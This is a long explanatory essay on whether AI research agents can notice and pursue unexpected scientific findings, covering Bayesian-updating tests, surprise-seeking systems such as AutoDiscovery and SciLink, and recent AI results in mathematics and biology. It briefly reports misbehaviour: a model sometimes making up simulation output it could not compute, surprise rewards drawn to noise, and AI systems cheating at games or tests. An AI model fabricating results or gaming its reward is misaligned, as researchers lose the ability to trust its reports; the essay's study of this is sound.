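Two cheap observations make the antibiotic 77 times as likely as before, which is probably enough to justify another test. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested whether language models can do this kind of calculation. They generated imaginary worlds, each with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments, and invented all the names so that a model could not rely on memory. The model received the prior, the exact probabilities governing each experiment, and the results so far. It then had to state the new probabilities and choose the next experiment.

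When the models had to answer without reasoning first, their final probability for the correct protein was more than 30 percentage points below that of a program applying Bayes' rule. With reasoning switched on, modern models came very close to the exact answer, and the best of them, Gemma-4-31B, matched the program throughout. A harder version has no formula for the answer, so it requires simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified simulation as the right method, but it sometimes made up the output when it had no way to run code. Once it could run Python, it wrote a working simulation and matched the program.

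Filbry and colleagues also asked models for the probabilities of related events, such as an event and its opposite. When each question came in a separate conversation, the answers contradicted each other in more than half of cases for almost every model and type of question. When the questions came in a single conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers contradicted each other in only 10% of cases. Copies of one model working separately may therefore rely on inconsistent estimates unless they share a record.

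### Why the results differ

These findings are compatible because the experimenters left different amounts of work to the agent. Filbry and colleagues supplied every hypothesis and the probability of every result. The agents that had to identify ions came up with their own hypotheses and tests, and Phukan's agents had to realise there was something to check. Models seem good at calculating what evidence implies once someone has told them what the evidence is and which explanations to compare, but they are less reliable at setting up the comparison themselves.

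In the antibiotic example, the laboratory benefits only if somebody listed the antibiotic as a possible explanation. Otherwise its prior is zero, no evidence can raise it, and a correct calculation divides all the probability between a bad design and a faulty incubator. A serendipitous discovery often depends on an explanation that nobody had listed, so applying Bayes' rule well removes only one of the obstacles.

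The choice of models also explains some of the gap. GPT-4o answers without extended reasoning, and Filbry and colleagues found that newer models also fail when they answer this way. But capable reasoning models still missed many deaths in *BlindToChange*, so newer models alone have not closed the gap. Separating the two explanations would require giving the same current model the same problem several times, spelling out a little less of it each time.

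One partial solution is to make the agent write down its beliefs. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026) introduce the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol. The agent enters each hypothesis in a registry with a probability, which it can change only by attaching evidence. It may declare a hypothesis supported at 80% or more and refuted at 20% or less. The researchers gave GPT-5.5 questions such as which crystal structures a particular simulation method favours for a family of compounds, and why.

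An agent that planned its work in the usual way, without the protocol, spent 83% of its steps on tests and never recorded a change of belief. When the same model used the protocol, it usually updated a probability straight after adding evidence. In one case, it gave a textbook explanation a 50% chance, lowered that to 14% after testing, and then looked for other explanations.

Some of this contrast is built into the experiment, which had only three runs on each side. The protocol gave one agent a tool for stating beliefs, and the measure was how often it used that tool. The other agent may have changed its mind without saying so. Takahara and Mizoguchi did not show that the protocol led to more accurate conclusions. They point out that the agent never overturned a hypothesis in which its initial confidence was above 70%. Perhaps it was confident only when it should have been, or perhaps its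 tests were too weak. Weak tests would be worrying for serendipity, because the most valuable anomalies often contradict a confident belief.

The protocol casts some doubt on a conclusion of Ríos-García and colleagues. They found that the software around a model accounted for only 1.5% of the variation in success they could explain, against 41.4% for the model's reasoning ability, and concluded that better software would not repair the faults. But the two kinds of software they compared differed mainly in how the agent wrote out its actions, and neither required it to track its beliefs. Model quality still mattered with the protocol. GPT-5.5 proposed about 15 hypotheses per run and settled all of them, while the older GPT-4.1 proposed four on average and in one run never connected its results to any of them.

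The registry still has a gap for serendipitous observations. Evidence must be attached to a hypothesis, so an observation that bears on none of the existing hypotheses has no obvious place unless the agent thinks of a new one for it.

### Models that have never heard of the answer

Real discoveries would make more natural tests than planted results, but modern models have already been trained on accounts of them. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows how much this can distort a test. A fairly small model was asked to identify which of two proposals reinterpreted an existing theory, as Einstein reinterpreted Lorentz's equations. It was right 87% of the time when the description used the real names, but only 48% of the time, no better than guessing, when the experimenters replaced them. Even with the names replaced, it recognised relativity every time, apparently from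 the form of the equation.

Memory may not explain the whole drop. The experimenters invented two of the five cases, so the model had no history to recall, yet its accuracy on them also fell, from 83% to 25%. Meaningful names may help a model reason as well as recall.

Telling a modern model to pretend that it is, for example, 1911 does not reliably remove its later knowledge, according to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026). A stricter method is to train a new model only on texts from before a given date. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on texts up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

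The largest such model described so far is talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (*Introducing talkie*, 2026) trained on 260 billion tokens (word fragments) of English text from before 1931. They suggest testing whether models of this kind can arrive at later inventions, such as Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent or Alan Turing's 1936 theoretical computing machine, but have not yet reported a result.

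Their early tests were simpler. They gave models trained on the old texts a few example programs in Python, a language invented decades after 1930, and asked for new ones. The models got a few right, all of them one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In one case, a model produced a decoder for a simple cipher by changing a plus sign to a minus in the encoding program. This shows some ability to go beyond the training texts, but far less than inventing the helicopter would require.

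Keeping later knowledge out of these models is difficult. Old books can have modern introductions, and libraries sometimes record the wrong date. Despite filtering, talkie contains information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. A modern Claude model also graded talkie's answers during its conversational training. The developer of GPT-1900, a smaller model trained on physics texts, had to make a separate version because the standard one was trained on some writing from after 1900 (the model card is *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*). *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a way to measure such leaks with questions about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. If a model correctly answers a question about an event after its cutoff, its training data probably includes later text.

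The cleanest models, trained only on old text, are still too weak for the test to mean much. There is far less old text than modern text, and scanning errors make it harder to learn from. Levine and colleagues think they can collect enough to train a model about as good as the original ChatGPT of 2022. If such a model failed to discover relativity, it could simply be because it wasn't good enough at physics.

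Cui tried a looser version with ordinary models, comparing their performance on neuroscience papers from before and after each model's training cutoff. All but one model did worse on the later papers. This suggests memory helps, but with only 30 papers in total, the later ones may just have been harder.

A researcher who asks a model to come up with general relativity also gives it the problem to solve. A test of serendipity would hide the discovery inside another task. For example, a researcher could give Thomas's 1950s observations of rabbits injected with papain to talkie, ask only whether the enzyme had damaged the rabbits' hearts, and see whether talkie mentioned their ears.

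### The missing experiment

In the most informative experiment, researchers would give AI agents and human scientists the same ordinary research task and plant a valuable anomaly that makes no difference to that task. Nobody seems to have run a good version of this experiment.

In the closest human precedent, a 2013 study, Trafton Drew and colleagues put a picture of a gorilla into scans that radiologists were searching for signs of disease, and 83% of the radiologists missed it. The gorilla was irrelevant to the task, as the anomaly in a test of AI agents should be, but it had no value as a discovery and nobody could investigate it further.

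In a better test, agents and scientists might try to maximise the yield of some chemical in a simulated laboratory, with a fixed number of experiments. The records would include a few dead cultures. Most would be artefacts of problems such as a faulty incubator, but one would result from a real effect with an obvious use. Both groups could use some of their experiments to investigate it. The effect would have to be new, so that it was not in any model's training data. The experimenters could invent one, as Filbry and colleagues invented their proteins, or ask laboratories for unpublished findings. Unpublished findings would be better, because the value of an invented effect is hard to judge.

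The experimenters would score the early steps separately, recording whether each participant mentioned the anomaly, offered a sensible explanation, ran a test and reported the outcome. They would also record how much of the budget went on artefacts. Afterwards they would show the anomaly to everyone who had missed it and ask what it might mean, like the direct questions in *BlindToChange*. Some participants would hear only about the yield, while others would also hear that the laboratory welcomed reports of anything odd and had set aside money to pursue them.

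Recruiting the scientists would be the main expense. The experiment would need nearly a hundred people in each group to distinguish reliably between a group that notices the anomaly 40% of the time and one that notices it 60% of the time. Each person could take part only once, because anyone who had missed an anomaly would be looking for one the next time. Agents can start afresh as often as necessary, but a thousand runs with one anomaly would show only how a model handles that anomaly, so the experimenters would need dozens of different ones. They would also need many tasks with no planted anomaly, in case the models learned to treat tasks as tests.

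If agents missed the anomaly while working but understood it when asked, clearer instructions and a budget for investigating surprises might fix the problem. If they couldn't make sense of it even then, they would need better scientific judgement. If the scientists missed it just as often, replacing them with agents would lose little at this step.

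## Systems built to look for surprises

An AI research agent that ignores everything outside its task might do better if finding surprises were the task. Several groups have built systems on this idea. Some search the scientific literature for connections that nobody has made. Others analyse data without a research question and pursue the results that differ most from the software's predictions.

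### Gaps in the literature

In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, noticed a connection between two sets of medical papers that did not cite each other. One set reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous. The other reported that people with Raynaud's disease, whose fingers turn white and numb in the cold, tend to have unusually viscous blood. Swanson proposed fish oil as a treatment, and a small clinical trial a few years later gave the idea some support. His approach, literature-based discovery, looks for two topics that are each linked to a third but never appear together. A computer can easily list such pairs, but most don't lead to a discovery.

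Jamshid Sourati and the sociologist James Evans later built a model that took account of scientists as well as their papers. Axios' *AI is speeding up scientific discoveries and helping to spot new ideas* describes how they mapped millions of links between papers that mention the same material or property, or that share an author. These links show which ideas scientists already working on related topics could easily come across. When run from various dates in the past, the model predicted later discoveries 50% to 400% better than one that had the same data but ignored the scientists. It also predicted who would make them, with a precision of more than 40%.

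They then tuned the model to "avoid the crowd" by favouring combinations that looked plausible but that scientists were unlikely to reach soon. These ideas were typically better than the human ones, according to Axios. Evans attributes this partly to the pressure to publish, which keeps researchers close to each other's work and to results they already have. Avoiding the crowd could be a useful corrective if AI tools otherwise draw scientists towards the same topics.

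But this approach is harder to test than ordinary prediction. Researchers can check a forecast of scientists' discoveries against what scientists later find. If a model proposes an idea because nobody is working near it, researchers will usually have no result to compare it with. An area may also be empty because people tried it, failed and published nothing. Evans told Axios that the ideas matter only if they deliver results, and that he was working with several laboratories on experiments to test the approach.

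### How AutoDiscovery measures surprise

AutoDiscovery, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, generates and tests its own hypotheses. The user supplies a dataset and a description of it, but no research question. Agents built on a language model then propose an analysis, predict its outcome (the hypothesis), write and run the code, and review the result.

*AUTODISCOVERY* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) explains how the system decides whether a result is surprising. Before the analysis, the system asks a language model many times whether the hypothesis is true. The answers vary, so the share of "true" answers can measure the model's belief. The system then shows the model the results and asks again, with 30 queries before and 30 after in the main experiments.

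The software converts these answers into a probability distribution for θ, the chance that the data support the hypothesis. After *k* "true" answers out of *n*, its mean is (1 + *k*) ÷ (2 + *n*). To get the later distribution, the software adds the second set of answers to the first.

Bayesian surprise measures how far apart the two distributions are:

Bayesian surprise = ∫ *p*(θ | results) × ln[*p*(θ | results) ÷ *p*(θ)] dθ

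Here *p*(θ) is the distribution before the results and *p*(θ | results) is the one after. The surprise is zero if the results change nothing, and large if they point to values of θ to which the model had assigned very little probability. The table shows three invented cases, each with ten answers.

| "True" answers before | "True" answers after | Average belief | Bayesian surprise | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
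| **3 of 10** | 10 of 10 | 0.33 → 0.64 | 2.47 | 1 |
| **9 of 10** | 10 of 10 | 0.83 → 0.91 | 0.36 | 0 |
| **9 of 10** | 3 of 10 | 0.83 → 0.59 | 1.97 | 0 |

The original system gave a reward only if the average belief crossed 0.5. In the last case, the results changed most of the model's answers, but its earlier confidence kept the average above 0.5.

Agarwal and colleagues added the two sets of answers together because they found that a model's answers after seeing evidence tend not to reflect its earlier belief. GPT-4o's belief that health is a strong predictor of lifespan was 0.96 at first. It dropped to 0.51 after the model read 25 facts in favour and 25 against, whereas combining the two sets of answers gave a more sensible 0.74.

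In February 2026 the team changed the reward to the size of the shift in average belief, which is easier to interpret. A case like the last one now earns partial credit.

### Choosing the next hypothesis

AutoDiscovery arranges its hypotheses in a tree. Each new hypothesis grows out of an earlier one, and the model that proposes it sees all the experiments on the branch leading to it. To decide which branch to extend, the software gives each a score:

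score = surprises ÷ visits + *C* × √(2 ln(visits to the parent) ÷ visits)

The first term is larger for branches that have produced more surprises per experiment, and the second is larger for branches that the search has visited less often. The constant *C* sets the balance between exploitation and exploration. Suppose one branch has produced 8 surprises in 20 visits, another has produced 1 in 4, and their parent has had 24 visits. With *C* = 1, the first scores 0.40 + 0.56 = 0.96 and the second scores 0.25 + 1.26 = 1.51. The software therefore extends the second branch, even though it has produced fewer surprises per visit.

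Agarwal and colleagues compared AutoDiscovery with four other methods on 21 datasets from fields such as biology, economics and behavioural science. Each method could test up to 500 hypotheses per dataset. One of the four proposed every hypothesis independently, another followed a single chain, a third always extended the branch with the best record, and the fourth kept the eight best candidates at each level. AutoDiscovery found 5% to 29% more surprises than the other methods and came first on 17 of the datasets.

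The tree search had an advantage with GPT-4o, but with o4-mini, a model trained to reason at length, it did no better than always extending the best branch. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that reasoning models propose fewer duplicates, which would leave fewer for the tree search to avoid. The comparison also counts only findings that surprised the model, which is what the search tries to maximise, so it is a poor measure of their quality.

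### Do people find the results surprising?

To test whether AutoDiscovery's findings surprised people, the team used an online platform to recruit raters with a master's degree or doctorate in a technical subject. Three of them rated each hypothesis. The findings surprised them 67% of the time. The team also tried searches in which the reward was the model's direct opinion of whether a hypothesis was surprising, interesting or useful. Findings from those searches surprised people only 11%, 15% and 21% of the time, respectively.

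This is good evidence that a measured shift in belief predicts human surprise better than a model's evaluation of its own ideas. However, the raters were not necessarily experts on the data, and they typically spent about a minute on each hypothesis. Among those who knew the subject well, the figure was 62%.

The other ratings are less encouraging because they barely differed between the four searches. On a scale from 0 to 1, people gave the findings average scores of 0.73 to 0.76 for interest and 0.78 to 0.80 for usefulness. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that these qualities are too subjective to guide a search. Alternatively, searching for surprises may not have produced more valuable findings.

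### What researchers and students found

Ai2 put AutoDiscovery online in February 2026, and by the end of May researchers had used it to generate more than 46,000 hypotheses, according to Ai2's *Introducing AutoDiscovery* (2026). The best-supported finding so far concerns invasive lobular carcinoma, which accounts for about 15% of US breast cancers. Doctors had thought this cancer a poor candidate for immunotherapy, which uses the immune system to fight cancer. Ai2 (2026) reports that AutoDiscovery found stronger signs of immune activity in these tumours than researchers had recognised.

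The data came from The Cancer Genome Atlas, one of the most studied cancer datasets. Researchers at the Providence Swedish Cancer Institute in Seattle then confirmed the pattern in a separate group of patients and in laboratory analysis of tumour samples. They would need a clinical trial to show whether immunotherapy helps. Even so, this comes close to the early steps of a serendipitous discovery, because nobody had asked the system about lobular cancer and one researcher said they might not otherwise have investigated the signal.

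In spring 2026, students in a University of Washington class used AutoDiscovery for several weeks on ten projects. Ai2's *Teaching future scientists to interrogate AI tools for scientific discovery* describes four of them.

For a group studying how lithium batteries age, AutoDiscovery found a correlation suggesting that regular tests of a battery's health may themselves wear it out. If so, the standard way of measuring ageing is flawed, but only a controlled experiment could show this. Another group found an apparent exception to a decades-old rule about where two methods of estimating an atom's charge disagree most. Students in the group found no published explanation for it.

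A third group wanted to know where to insert a light-sensitive segment into a protein. The tool's best hypothesis was that successful insertions were anchored at a few strong points instead of many weak ones. This held for every design the students had tested in the laboratory. The hypothesis was useful to them but hardly new, since it matched a long-established principle of protein binding.

The fourth group ran AutoDiscovery on 24,000 simulated nuclear reactor designs. About half of the hypotheses were illogical, and none were worth pursuing. With real reactor measurements, the system produced about 15 promising leads. The students blamed the simulated data, arguing that the system judges surprise against knowledge of the real world. That can't be the whole explanation, because the exception to the rule about charges came from six million simulations of polymers.

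Ai2 chose which projects to describe, and there was no comparison group using ordinary statistics. The students agreed that the tool suggested ideas they might not have tested, but that using it required more of them as researchers, since they had to work out how it had reached each result.

### Checking observations against the literature

SciLink, released in 2025 by a team led from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, looks for results that are new to science rather than results that surprise a model. It is meant to run alongside a normal experiment and examine everything in the data, including things unrelated to the original question. *Operationalizing Serendipity* (Yao, Samantray and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a remedy for autonomous laboratories that are too focused on efficiency to catch unplanned findings.

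SciLink begins with data such as a microscope image. Specialised programs locate the atoms or separate the signals, and a language model turns their output into specific claims. Another agent searches the literature to see whether anyone has already reported them. SciLink then scores each claim from 1 (textbook knowledge) to 5 (a finding that challenges established theory). For claims that look promising, it builds a model of the atoms and prepares the input files for a physics simulation. It can also recommend the next measurement.

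Yao and colleagues demonstrated SciLink on three materials. In an image of a single layer of molybdenum disulfide, it found missing sulfur atoms arranged in lines and scored the finding 2, meaning others had already reported it. Its claims about a disordered sheet of graphene oxide scored 3, including one it made after a human expert suggested considering wrinkles in the sheet. Its findings on a film of organic semiconductor scored 2, and it proposed scanning the film's bright spots in finer detail.

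These demonstrations show that SciLink's parts work together. The team says the demonstrations were not meant to produce discoveries, and it reports no results from the simulations. It also did not test SciLink on new, unpublished data. The team calls this the true test and says it would need a wider community effort. None of the demonstrations gave the system a main task and a separate anomaly to notice, so it is unknown whether SciLink would catch the kind of finding it was built for.

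Novelty is also an imperfect signal. The system can over-interpret its data, and its literature search did not cover figures, so it could label a finding as new when another paper had plotted it. Artefacts are a deeper problem because scientists rarely publish them, so a strange pattern caused by a faulty detector may look completely new. A search could also lead the system to label a real discovery as already known. Engineers at Bell had recorded the excess noise in their antennas before Penzias and Wilson, and a search that found those measurements might have led to this mistake with the cosmic background radiation.

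### When a surprise means little

A result may count as surprising only because the model lacked relevant knowledge. In Ai2's launch example, AutoDiscovery found that two mutations occurred together in breast cancers less often than chance would predict. Its average belief rose from 0.50 to 0.82, which counted as a strong surprise. But a belief of 0.50 favors neither outcome, so the result didn't contradict a prior expectation. A specialist might already have expected it.

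Agarwal and colleagues accept that surprising a model is only a proxy for surprising people. They expect models' knowledge to approach human knowledge quickly, and suggest using the published literature when measuring belief. Since February 2026 the model has also been able to abstain, which helps to separate ignorance from evenly balanced evidence. Some evidence suggests that the models have enough knowledge to be useful. *Revealing What Was Missed*, by Paulson, Stanton and Reitz, reports that AutoDiscovery reproduced several well-established findings from cancer data and rated them unsurprising.

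The original system also measured each initial belief as though it had run no earlier experiments, so it could earn several rewards for variations on one finding. Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026) tested a correction in *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, giving the model the 25 most similar earlier findings before it stated its initial belief. In runs of 200 hypotheses, the average number of surprises fell from 85 to 53. Experts agreed that earlier findings were relevant to 30% of the surprises they examined in neuroscience and 25% in social science.

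Changing the reward to match the stricter measure made almost no difference to the search, so the team changed how the system chose hypotheses to test. The new version discards near-duplicates, favours hypotheses unlike those it has already tested, and skips any for which earlier findings would shift the model's belief by more than 0.2. It found 31% more surprises that held up under the stricter measure.

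That last filter could be a mistake. If the data contradict what earlier findings led the model to expect, the result is an anomaly in Merton's sense, and the filter would prevent the test that reveals it. Such cases are not rare. Showing the model its earlier findings removed just over half of the original surprises but also created new ones equal to 16% of the original number. Agarwal and colleagues concede that their method may suppress hypotheses worth revisiting when evidence conflicts.

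A program that earns a reward whenever its predictions fail can get stuck watching static, because static is never predictable. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) traces this "noisy TV problem" through decades of work on artificial curiosity. The usual remedy is to reward the program for how fast its predictions improve. But this improvement can be hard to estimate, and in WorldLLM, a system that refines written theories of a simulated environment, rewarding plain prediction error worked better.

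AutoDiscovery can find chance patterns in a dataset if it tests enough hypotheses. Suppose it tests 500 hypotheses that the model rates as unlikely, of which 10 are true. If the tests detect 80% of the true ones and wrongly support 5% of the false ones, they will produce 8 real surprises and about 25 flukes. Retesting these results on independent data would leave about 6 real surprises and 1 fluke. This is why the second group of patients mattered so much for the finding about lobular cancer.

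Most of AutoDiscovery's surprises were hypotheses that the model had rated as likely but the data did not support. But a small or noisy dataset will fail to support many true hypotheses. One example analysis in the 2025 paper tests for an interaction between education and brain pathology in only 80 people, and a null result there would be weak evidence that no interaction exists.

Errors in the data may attract the search even more strongly. If someone has swapped two labels in a table, the results will contradict the model's predictions, and the reward will direct more experiments to that part of the data. Two annotators from the 2025 team checked 175 analyses of one dataset and judged that about 98% were valid and faithfully carried out, but even a correctly coded analysis will give wrong results if it relies on a mislabelled column. Finding the error may be useful, though the search can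 waste experiments on it, as with any artefact.

Even a real surprise can be worthless. Agarwal and colleagues defend their reward by citing Feng Shi and James Evans, who found that improbable combinations of ideas in research often predict its impact. But Shi and Evans studied research by scientists, who had presumably filtered out many improbable ideas that were also pointless. AutoDiscovery has no such filter. Ai2 says people should provide one, and describes the system as a way to amplify scientific expertise rather than replace it. This is reasonable for a research tool, but it means the system still depends on people's research taste.

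### Data that somebody chose to collect

AutoDiscovery chooses its own questions. Amayuelas and colleagues argue that a fully curious agent must choose for itself what to investigate, and they think AutoDiscovery comes closest among the systems they examine, although it still works within datasets that people supply. Its instructions forbid the agents to use any variable they cannot derive from the columns provided. This is a sensible precaution against invented data, but it also keeps the system from coming across anything that nobody recorded.

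Ai2 says in its launch announcement that "every dataset holds findings no one has looked for yet." The lobular cancer result supports this claim. A machine that can test hundreds of hypotheses overnight may find a great deal in old data.

SciLink could go a little further, because it can recommend new measurements, including ones that use a different instrument. In the semiconductor film demonstration, it recommended a closer scan of spots it had already detected, but the published example ends before anyone carries out the scan.

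## What AI research systems have found so far

By December 2026, AI systems had solved several famous open problems in mathematics and computer science and designed some proteins that worked in laboratory tests. In nearly all cases, a person chose the question and knew in advance what would count as an answer. AI systems have much more rarely found something valuable that nobody had asked for, and when they did, a person, rather than the system, usually noticed it.

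### Proofs of old conjectures

The strongest evidence of AI systems' research ability is their proofs that VP ≠ VNP, which had been an open question since the late 1970s. Anthropic and then OpenAI released the proofs on 23 November 2026, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The question is an algebraic relative of P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

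VP ≠ VNP concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. If the top row is *a*, *b* and the bottom row is *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. In a larger table, both are sums of all the products that take one number from each row and column, but half of the products in the determinant have a minus sign. A table with 20 rows has more than two billion billion such products. The minus signs allow a shortcut that lets a computer find the determinant in several thousand steps. The new proofs show that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, since no method that uses only additions and multiplications can keep the number of steps within a fixed power of the table's size.

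Both companies supplied versions for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. In *VP ≠ VNP*, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow (2026) called the result "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year".

Experts had worked on the VP ≠ VNP problem for more than four decades, so the proofs leave little doubt that AI systems can find long arguments that people have missed. They also make it hard to argue that models only repeat what they have read. But nobody had to recognise the value of an odd result, because Leslie Valiant had stated the problem in 1979, most of the field expected this answer, and software could confirm the proof.

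Other AI results did contradict expectations. In October 2026 OpenAI published a way to multiply two *n*-digit numbers in very slightly fewer than *n* log *n* steps. The mathematician David Harvey (2026), in a note on the algorithm, says most experts had believed *n* log *n* was the limit. The answer was surprising, but people had been asking the question for decades, and the result's importance was immediately obvious.

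The same release contained a faster algorithm for the Fourier transform, the standard way of splitting a signal into frequencies. This raised a new question, how much faster the transform could get, though any specialist would have asked it on reading the result. According to Andreas Maier (2026) in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, OpenAI also answered that question on 24 November, at least for the standard type of circuit, where the transform takes about *n* times the square root of log *n* operations and cannot be done in fewer.

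Nobody seems to have reported an AI system that found a different problem worth studying while trying to prove one of these theorems. It may be too early to tell. Mathematicians often value a proof more for its method than for the theorem, and they had been able to study the proofs of VP ≠ VNP for less than two weeks.

Mathematics also suits AI systems because checking an answer takes little time. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* acknowledges that most recent AI discoveries have come from areas where verification is relatively fast. For example, AI agents have been solving several problems a month from the collection left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Verification is slower in most of natural science because somebody has to run an experiment.

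### The 950 agents

The closest thing to a serendipitous discovery by AI agents in natural science is also one of the most disputed. Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (23 September 2026) that its Claude agents had found a new system of enzymes in DNA databases "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

Protein databases hold billions of sequences, most of which nobody has examined. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that biologists usually search these databases with software that sorts sequences by features chosen in advance. Sequences that are unusual in other ways go unnoticed unless an expert happens to read them in raw form, and experts can read only a tiny fraction. The team, which works at Anthropic, wanted to know whether a language model could examine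 the raw sequences instead. They chose reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, as a test case.

Zhang Mengran (2026) reports in *AI智能体自主发现未知酶系统*, published in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, that the scientists then gave Claude one prompt, asking it to find new reverse transcriptases that deserved attention. About 950 agents worked in parallel for 21 hours and sifted through nearly 200,000 of these enzymes. They picked out 3,500 candidate systems and narrowed these to 20 for further study, a figure also given in The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026).

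One agent was reading the DNA beside the gene for an unusual enzyme in a phage, a virus that infects bacteria, when it found a row of evenly spaced repeats. It compared the enzyme with known families, counted the repeats, searched the literature and sent its findings to the scientists. They gave the name ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptase, to the system made up of the enzyme, a partner gene of unknown function, and the repeats, each about 200 DNA letters long.

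The repeats attracted attention because they resemble CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists have adapted to edit genes. The scientists showed that cells copy the ART repeats into distinct RNAs during infection, so the pattern is not an artefact of the database. They don't yet know what the system does.

In this case, people chose the family of enzymes, and an agent noticed the anomaly without being told to look for repeats. Yoon and colleagues support this with the logs of the run, and they also found signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. Still, the finding was less accidental than Fleming's, because the agents were already looking for unusual enzymes and the prompt invited them to report anything interesting.

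### What the biologists objected to

Some biologists were angry about the announcement. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes a widely shared post by one biologist. The biologist argued that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery comes from working out what the cluster does. The chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly endorsed the post. MIT Technology Review concluded that the agents had helped with laboratory grunt work but had not made a discovery.

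Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was more positive. After reviewing the material, he called it an exciting example of agents contributing to biological discovery and thought the repeats deserved further study.

The critics are right that most of the work remains. Of the five steps, the agents handled exposure and noticing and began interpretation, while people did the laboratory follow-up. But an early step can matter a lot even when it is easy for an expert. CRISPR's history began in 1987, when Japanese researchers studying another gene in *E. coli* reported peculiar repeats next to it. They couldn't explain the repeats either, and biologists took about twenty years to establish that they belong to an immune system. Most odd repeats presumably lead nowhere, so the comparison shows only that ART might be important.

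Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen raised a more damaging objection, saying his team had already found this pattern. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he also said the team had been sharing its research with Claude, and he wondered whether Anthropic's system had learned from those conversations. Anthropic denies that it did, and Mestre has stopped using Claude.

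If the denial is correct, this is a case of multiple discovery. The agents couldn't claim priority, but it would count in their favour as observers that they spotted something a specialist had also thought worth pursuing. If the model had somehow absorbed Mestre's work, the episode would show very little about the agents' ability to notice promising patterns. The logs alone aren't enough to tell which happened, because they record what an agent looked at and wrote, but not why it found the pattern interesting.

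It would help to know how the other finalists turned out, and how many equally good systems the agents passed over. A comparison with biologists would be harder, since no team of people could read through 200,000 candidates in a day. The agents' advantage is mainly that they can examine more DNA than people can. An expert who looked at the right stretch would probably have seen the repeats.

### Proteins and powders

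Claude's protein designs have stronger laboratory support than ART, but they involved much less surprise. People chose 15 targets, and Claude designed binders for them, small proteins that attach tightly to a target, as many drugs do. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that two outside firms, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested the designs. More than 20% of them worked, whereas Anthropic puts the usual rate in the field at 10% to 15%. Some bound several times more tightly than the best published result.

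Adaptyv, which runs an automated laboratory that accepts designs from people and agents over the internet, judged that the models matched or exceeded human experts on many tasks. Its machines perform the same experiments many times faster than a person working by hand. However, each test measures whether the protein binds to its target, so a design that failed to bind but did something more useful would count as a failure.

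Earlier autonomous laboratories had a similar record. *A mobile robotic chemist* (Burger et al., 2020) describes a robot at the University of Liverpool that ran 688 experiments in eight days to find a better catalyst for making hydrogen from water. It found a mixture about six times as active as the ones it began with. The researchers chose the ingredients and the measure of success, and the robot searched the combinations.

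The A-Lab at Berkeley is a more instructive case because its results turned out to be doubtful. Szymanski and colleagues reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (2023) that in 17 days the lab had made 41 of the 58 new inorganic compounds it attempted. Computer calculations had predicted that the targets would be stable. Robots mixed and heated the powders, and software checked each product by comparing its X-ray scattering pattern with the one expected for the target.

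In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman and colleagues (2024) re-examined the A-Lab's data and concluded that it had not discovered any new materials. They think about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds. The predictions assumed that each metal has its own regular positions in the crystal, but in many real materials different metal atoms share positions at random, and chemists had already described these disordered versions.

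The A-Lab's software interpreted each X-ray pattern using a list of explanations that did not properly represent the disordered compounds, so it could easily overlook a mismatch between the sample and the target. Human chemists noticed the problem because they knew what such materials usually look like, and they reclassified a claimed discovery as an artefact. Software with the same gap in its list could just as easily mistake a real discovery for a routine result.

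### Surprises that people recognised

In a few well-documented cases, a program produced something unplanned and a researcher saw its value. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) collects 26 stories of AI systems surprising their developers. Scientists recounted 16 of them firsthand for the collection. Most are about systems that cheated at a game or a test, but some concern research findings. The stories were chosen for being surprising, so they can't show how often such surprises happen.

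The best example comes from quantum physics. In 2014 Mario Krenn, then a doctoral student, wrote a program to design experiments with entangled photons, particles of light whose properties are linked. If two photons always have the same colour, and the colour can be red or green, physicists call the entanglement two-dimensional. With three possible colours, it is three-dimensional. Krenn wanted to produce more complex kinds of entanglement.

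Krenn's program combined virtual versions of his laboratory equipment, at first at random, and calculated what each arrangement would produce. When an arrangement produced an interesting form of entanglement, the program added it to its toolbox for use in later designs. Krenn allowed the program two crystals that emit pairs of photons. Each pair could be entangled in three dimensions, so he assumed the program could achieve at most 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions.

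A week later the program had found a design with ten. Krenn and his supervisor, Anton Zeilinger, spent several days working out how this was possible. Krenn had assumed that each crystal would produce one pair. In the program's design, all the photons came from the same crystal, but the light paths were arranged so that nothing determined which crystal it was. Quantum mechanics allows both possibilities at once, and this gave the photons an extra way to be entangled.

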